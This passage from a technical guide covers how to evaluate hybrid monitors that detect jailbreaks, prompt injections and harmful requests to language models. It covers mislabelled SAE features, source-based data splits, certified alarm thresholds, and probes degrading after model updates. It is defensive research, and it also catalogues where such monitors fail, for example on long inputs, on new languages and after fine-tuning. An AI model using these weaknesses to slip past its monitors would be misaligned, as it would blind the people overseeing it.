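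The gap between languages is probably smaller in practice than in this table. Karne chose the features because they were active on English and Russian, which favours those languages. The test also used only the last token, so it counted a feature as missing even if it had been active earlier in the sentence. A monitor that takes each feature's maximum over the text would miss fewer features. Neither point affects the comparison between the two alphabets much. A missing label is weak evidence that the subject is absent, especially in a language with little training data.

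A label can also misdescribe the kind of thing a feature detects. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) examines 25 features that an earlier method selects as a defence against jailbreaks. The method compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak and picks the features whose activity on the request changes most. The natural reading seems to be that these features detect harmful intent and the jailbreak switches them off.

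To check this, Lin and colleagues measured how much of the earlier text each feature depends on. They calculated how strongly a small change to each earlier token would affect the feature, scaled these influences to add up to 1, and took the entropy of the result. A feature that depends on a single token scores 0 bits, and one that depends equally on 32 tokens scores 5 bits. In their examples, a feature that detects the name "Robert" scored near the bottom of the scale, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0.

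Of the 25 jailbreak features, 21 scored 0. These features detect the start of a text rather than harm. They were active almost only on the first token of the plain request, and they stop activating when a jailbreak puts other text before the request.

These features nevertheless worked as a defence. Lin and colleagues steered the model, which means that they added the features' directions to its activations while it ran. They then counted how many of 404 jailbreak attempts it resisted:

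| Directions added | Strength | Attempts resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 88.7% |
| The 21 positional features | 2.04 | 91.1% |
| The other 4 features | 2.40 | 50.4% |
| A random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% |
| A random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% |

The four features that do respond to content produced no gain. A random direction of the same strength as all 25 features produced about 70% of their gain, so much of the effect wasn't specific to any feature. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that a feature's name is accurate. The experiment covered one model and one selection method, and it used the features to change the model's behaviour, not to monitor it. However, picking a monitor's features by comparing two sets of prompts could lead to the same mistake if the sets differ in layout.

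Simple tests can catch many of these errors before a label reaches a reviewer. For the feature "instruction addressed to an assistant", a researcher could:

- Move the same instruction from the start of the tool result to the middle, which would have exposed the 21 positional features.
- Insert the words that most often activate the feature into an ordinary invoice. If the feature becomes active, it responds to the words and doesn't need an instruction.
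- Reword or translate the instruction, and separately shuffle its words. A feature that tracks the meaning should survive the rewording better than the shuffling.

Lin and colleagues ran versions of the last two tests on features related to reasoning and found that the distance measure matched the results only moderately well. It separated word-driven features from context-dependent ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84. The measure can help researchers decide which features to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

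### Rules made of named concepts

A monitor can avoid the sidechannel by raising alarms with explicit rules over named concepts, as GATEWATCH does. The rules then fully explain each alarm because the monitor uses nothing else, but the explanation is only as accurate as the concepts' names.

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built such a monitor to detect harmful prompts to Llama-3.2-1B. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the model's activations for 1,500 harmful prompts and kept the 473 features that were active often enough. They sorted these with GPT-4.1's help and set aside 339 as junk because they responded to punctuation, common words or stock phrases. One responded to the word "here" in a sentence that the researchers had added to the start of every prompt. The other 134 features responded to meaningful words, and GPT-4.1 grouped the prompts that activated them into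 categories of harm.

Each feature counts as present on a token when its value passes a threshold, and the researchers tried several rules for combining them. They tested the rules on 250 harmful prompts and 250 ordinary ones:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 134 features is present | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Features are present at least 8 times in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
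| At least 8 features are present on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| All 134 features are present somewhere in the prompt | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3, a trained safety classifier about the same size as the monitored model, caught 39.2% of harmful prompts with no false alarms. The best rule caught twice as many, but with a false-alarm rate that few operators could accept. The paper doesn't compare the two at the same false-alarm rate. Aswal and Hudelot also searched for the thresholds and counts that gave the best results and mention no separate validation set, so the rules would probably do worse on new prompts.

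The feature names are less informative than the design suggests. Of the 134 features, 131 were strongly active on prompts from "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", by far the broadest category. If eight of them are present on one word, a reviewer can see exactly how the rule produced its result but learns little about what kind of harm to look for. This may be partly because the SAE was trained, and the features selected, using only harmful prompts. Neither step favoured features that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, or one kind of harm from another. The activations also came from the model's first block, where they mostly reflect individual words. A version trained on both harmful and harmless prompts, at a later layer, would be a fairer test of whether rules over named concepts can work.

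## Testing a hybrid monitor before relying on it

Before an operator relies on a hybrid monitor, a researcher should test it in four steps, in order. The first is to split the data so that the test cases are really new, because a bad split invalidates all the later results. The researcher then measures what each block of features adds, sets the alarm threshold on separate cases, and tries the monitor on new domains, languages and model versions.

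### Splitting by source

Keeping all ten attempts at one agent task on the same side of the train-test split, as in the pre-test, removes the examples most similar to the test cases from the training data. But tasks from the same benchmark also share formatting, vocabulary and length, and a monitor can learn to detect those instead of danger.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much the scores of classifiers that detect malicious prompts depend on how the data is split into training and test sets. The classifiers were logistic regressions on a model's activations. The data was about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, including jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool results, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary requests. Standard cross-validation splits the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing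 trains the classifier on all the datasets except one and scores it on that one.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Three other models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 with cross-validation and 0.829 to 0.920 with datasets held out. Six of the datasets had official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy:

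| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset also in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
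| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

Many of the datasets contain only one class. All the Enron emails are harmless, for example, so a classifier that recognises an Enron email can label it correctly without having learned anything about attacks. The source is easy to recognise, since a separate classifier identified the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts using SAE features and 89.1% using raw activations, while guessing would give about 6%. But single-class datasets can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the classes.

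Pooling may have caused part of the fall in AUROC, because the held-out scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two datasets) whose scales may differ. But the ranking was also poor within some datasets. AUROCs within the mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

Named features make it possible to see which inputs depend on a particular source. Fomin refitted a classifier on SAE features without each dataset in turn and computed each feature's retention,

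*r* = minᵢ (weight without dataset *i*) / (weight with all datasets).

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.15. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B had a retention below 0.5. The 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and the Llama figure ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at a cutoff of 0.7.

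Fomin removed the 14 suspect features on Llama, but this did not fix the classifier. The average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin also proposed multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention before showing it to a reviewer, but this would hide features that triggered the alarm. Showing the true contributions and marking the unreliable features would be more accurate.

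A held-out dataset can share prompts with the training datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, were exact duplicates across datasets, so some held-out prompts were also in the classifier's training data. A researcher should remove near-copies before splitting the data by source.

How much data to hold out for testing depends on the inputs the operator expects. Fomin's accuracy on two datasets of directly harmful requests was 71.1% when one dataset was held out at a time, but fell to 44.6% when both were left out of training. An operator who expects new tasks in a familiar application can split the data by task, but one who expects new kinds of attack needs to hold out all the examples of some kinds.

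### Removing and shuffling blocks

With the split fixed, the researcher trains and tests several versions of the monitor on the same cases:

- the named features alone
- the activations alone
- both blocks
- both blocks, with one of them shuffled before training

The monitor with both blocks has to beat the better of the two single-block versions. Gao's joint monitor on LASR did not meet this requirement, because it outperformed the text monitor but not the probe.

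Shuffling a block gives each case the values from another, randomly chosen case, so the block is unrelated to the label. If a monitor trained with a shuffled block does as well as one trained with the real block, the apparent gain didn't come from information in that block. It might come from extra tuning or a change in the effective penalty on the weights.

Researchers can also shuffle blocks after training, as in the swaps described earlier, to see how much the monitor relies on each one. Alansari and colleagues did this with their three groups of hand-designed features for hallucination detection. Their detectors relied most on the hidden-state features, while shuffling the probability features usually changed the AUROC little. In some settings, shuffling a group raised the AUROC, which suggests that its features hurt detection there.

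A large fall in AUROC after shuffling a block of inputs shows that the monitor relies on that block, but not that the block adds anything. Suppose the named features and the activations produce identical scores, each with an AUROC of 0.921, and the monitor averages them. Dropping either block and retraining leaves the AUROC unchanged. But if half the cases are unsafe, shuffling one block in the finished monitor lowers its AUROC to 0.79, because half of each score now comes from the wrong case.

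Every version of the monitor needs the same amount of tuning, with the same number of layers, penalties and random starting points to choose from. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points. Choosing the one with the best validation result, instead of a typical one, lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points. That is a large gain relative to their selected probe's error of 2.64%, and it could be mistaken for a benefit of combining methods if only the combined monitor received the extra attempts.

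A researcher can compute a 95% confidence interval for the gain with a paired bootstrap over groups. The computer randomly draws groups from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It then scores both monitors on the drawn groups and records the difference. It repeats the whole procedure several thousand times (Gao used 5,000), and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

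Comparing the monitors case by case measures the gain more precisely because both are tested on the same easy and hard cases. Suppose that, of 100 independent unsafe cases, one monitor catches 70 and the combined monitor catches those 70 and five more. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the gain of about −7 to 17 percentage points. Pairing them gives an interval of about 1 to 10 points, which excludes zero.

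Resampling whole groups of related cases avoids claiming too much precision. If 100 cases are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and all attempts at a task turn out alike, the test contains only ten independent results. The correct confidence interval is then about three times as wide as one that treats the attempts as independent.

### Setting the threshold on separate cases

A threshold chosen on the training data is too low if the monitor has overfitted, because safe cases it has never seen tend to get higher scores. Choosing the threshold on the test data inflates the reported detection rate. The researcher therefore needs a third set of cases for calibration, from groups that appear in neither of the other sets. For AgentDojo, Gao used 345 cases for training, 119 for calibration and 119 for testing, with no user task in more than one set.

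Even with separate data, a threshold can be too low by chance. If 5 of 100 safe calibration cases score above it, the measured false positive rate is 5%, but the true rate is above 5% about 62% of the time. Gao used a more cautious rule, accepting a threshold only if the true rate is within the limit at a stated confidence level.

Let α be the highest acceptable false positive rate and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The researcher takes *m* independent safe cases and sets the threshold at their highest score, so that only higher scores raise an alarm. Imagine the score that exactly a fraction α of all safe cases would exceed. The threshold is too low only if all *m* calibration cases fall below that score, which happens with probability (1 − α)^*m*. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

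*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With α = δ = 0.05, the right side is 58.4, so the researcher needs at least 59 independent safe cases. Stricter limits need many more:

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Safe cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are the minimum numbers needed to certify any threshold. With more cases, the researcher can choose a lower threshold and catch more unsafe cases. Gao's 100 safe calibration cases for AgentDojo allowed a threshold at the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit. The 23 safe cases for ST-WebAgentBench were too few for either limit. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, but reporting that as a success would be misleading.

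### When certified thresholds fail

Certification limits false alarms only if the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will face. On AgentDojo, thresholds certified for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% with the probe (14 of 75 cases) and 20.0% with the joint monitor. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been under 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The test tasks evidently differed in some way that raised the scores of safe attempts.

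The certificate also doesn't guarantee detection. Gao's prompt-averaging monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% threshold and only four at the 10% threshold. A few safe attempts with very high scores barely reduce the AUROC, but the threshold has to be above nearly all of them. With only 38 cases, the true detection rate at the 5% threshold could be as high as 9%, which would still be poor.

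Selecting monitors by AUROC can lead to the wrong choice. In an exploratory analysis, Gao retrained the LASR probe to rank cases well only at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the certified 10% threshold it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% threshold reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The method is unproven, but the result shows that AUROC can fall while detection at a given threshold improves.

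An average false positive rate can also hide the fact that most false alarms come from one group. At the 5% limit, the text monitor for AgentDojo had an overall false positive rate of 2.7%. Both of its false alarms came from the simulated Slack application, where the rate was 14%. Two alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but an operator should check the false positive rate for each application before trusting the average.

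### From single checks to alarms per task

An agent that pays a bill may read ten tool results on the way, and the monitor checks each one. If every check has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe task is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

If a monitor runs 20 independent checks on each task, and each check has a 5% false positive rate, the monitor would wrongly flag 64.2% of harmless tasks on average. To keep that figure at 5% with ten checks, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%. But errors are rarely independent. Ten checks with a 5% false positive rate each can wrongly flag between 5% and 50% of harmless tasks, depending on how their errors overlap, so the rate for a single check is not enough to predict how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

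The remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks. For each safe task, the researcher uses the highest score from any check as the task's score. The certification rule then applies to tasks, and the data already reflect any overlap between errors. Gao treated each set of ten AgentDojo attempts this way.

Counting each attempt separately can change a monitor's measured false alarm rate. When Gao recalibrated for one attempt per case, the 10% threshold gave false alarms on 8.8% of cases for the text monitor and 11.8% for the joint monitor, compared with 20% for both in sets of ten. These rates come from 34 safe cases, so the difference is uncertain. An operator whose agent retries failed tasks should still decide in advance whether to count each attempt separately.

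### How many alarms are real

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of unsafe cases than real traffic does. Suppose an operator monitors one million requests, of which one in 10,000 is unsafe. The monitor has a TPR of 64%, about what Gao's joint monitor reached on the high-stakes conversations, and an FPR of 1%.

| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 64 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |

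Only one alarm in 157 is real. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 335 hours finding 64 unsafe requests. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, more than 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0064%, or one safe request in 15,600. Certifying that rate would take at least 47,000 independent safe requests. An operator with real traffic can collect that many, but a benchmark with a few hundred safe cases is too small.

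A second monitor can filter out many of the false alarms. If it checks the 10,063 alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones but only 1% of the false ones, about 58 real and 100 false alarms remain. The researcher should measure that 1% rate on the first monitor's false alarms, because those safe requests are harder to classify than ordinary ones.

### New domains

Calibration cases should resemble the traffic the monitor will see, while shift tests should deliberately differ from it. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on ordinary requests that had nothing to do with coding and measured false alarms on coding requests. They also tested probes trained on short prompts on very long ones, where the ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three of their probes, which differ in how they combine information from the tokens:

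| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 learned scores, maximum of each over all tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Attention-weighted averages over 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

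Taking the maximum across tokens avoids the dilution caused by averaging, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra check does in a long agent task. Max-pooled SAE features may have the same problem. Training on long prompts also works, but it took 22 times as much compute.

Researchers should compare raw activations with SAE features again on each new domain, since the better of the two can change. With whole datasets held out, Fomin found that raw activations beat SAE features on Llama-3.1-8B (AUROCs of 0.912 and 0.838), but SAE features were more accurate on Gemma-3-27B (76.2% against 68.3%). On Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier on SAE features caught every injection in a dataset of tool results, while the one on raw activations from the same layer caught 28.7%. On a dataset of mostly jailbreaks, raw activations did better by 9 points.

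A hybrid monitor would need such differences to do better under shift, but Fomin didn't combine the two blocks. The comparison for tool results also used a fixed threshold, so the raw classifier may have ranked the injections well but given them all low scores. That would be a calibration problem, and adding SAE features would be a needlessly complicated way to fix it.

### New languages

Transfer between languages can depend on the direction, so a monitor that transfers well one way still needs to be tested the other way. Alansari and colleagues' hallucination detector for the multilingual model Aya had an AUROC of 0.829 when trained and tested on English, and 0.760 when trained and tested on Arabic. The AUROC was 0.734 when the detector was trained on English and tested on Arabic, but only 0.573 when it was trained on Arabic and tested on English.

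Named features also need to be tested across languages, because word lists and SAE features can both miss an injection written in another language. Operators should score the named features and the learned representation separately in every language they support, because a combined score can hide the failure of one until the other fails too.

### New versions of the model

Operators change their models often, sometimes without considering the result a new version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, changed the models in 12 ways, and tested the old probes without retraining them. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse.

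Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights lowered it that much in 43% of combinations, and in 54% when the model was also quantized. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the combinations all come from the same two models and four datasets.

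The damage depended on the target. Across all updates, large falls affected 57% of the combinations for personal information but only 8% of those for refusal. Small changes in AUROC could also hide larger losses at a strict threshold. For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, while the median TPR at 1% FPR fell by 12 percentage points. The TPR figure is rough because each probe had at most about 150 safe test cases, so a 1% FPR means one or two false alarms.

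In most cases the information was still in the activations, but in a different direction. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts and fitted a map A that approximates the old activations from the new ones. The old probe *h* then scores a new activation vector **h**′ as *h*(A**h**′). Of 216 combinations tested, 111 had deteriorated enough to need repair, and the map repaired all of them by Duan's criterion, which required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. The probes for personal information recovered much more than that, with AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861 after repair compared with 0.855 before the update.

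### What to refit after an update

After the monitored model is fine-tuned, the activation block is the first part of a hybrid monitor to repair. This block contains every feature computed from the model's internals, including named ones such as SAE features and hand-designed measurements. The operator can start with a map fitted on unlabelled texts and retrain the probe if labelled test cases show that the map isn't enough. Duan tested the map only with linear probes, so an operator who wants to keep an old SAE and its labels has to check whether they still work on the mapped activations.

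Word counts, tool names and answers from a separate model don't depend on the monitored model's activations. If the label describes the text, such as whether a request is high-stakes, the part of the monitor that uses these features can usually stay the same when the monitored model is updated. If the label describes what the agent does, the operator needs new runs and should refit both blocks, because the updated agent may follow injections that the old one ignored.

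In either case, the operator should refit the small model that combines the blocks and set a new threshold on fresh calibration cases. Duan judged repairs by AUROC, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though a frozen threshold would then trigger more alarms. A completely new model needs a new probe, since Duan studied only updates that kept the same architecture.

### Symptoms and likely causes

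| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| AUROC is near 1 with random splits and much lower with whole sources held out | The monitor recognises the source of a case |
| Both blocks together do no better than one | The blocks overlap, or the activations overfit and crowd out the named features |
| A shuffled block gives the same gain as the real one | Unequal tuning |
| Shuffling a block after training hurts, but retraining without it doesn't | The other block contains the same information |
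| AUROC is high, but few detections at the threshold | A few safe cases have very high scores |
| False alarms are well above the certified limit | Calibration cases differ from the traffic, or the limit applies to single checks and the count to whole tasks |
| Almost all alarms are false, although the FPR matches the test | Unsafe cases are much rarer than in the test set |
| False alarms rise sharply on long inputs | The monitor takes a maximum over many tokens |
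| The activation block gets worse after fine-tuning, but the text block doesn't | The activations have shifted and need realignment or a new probe |
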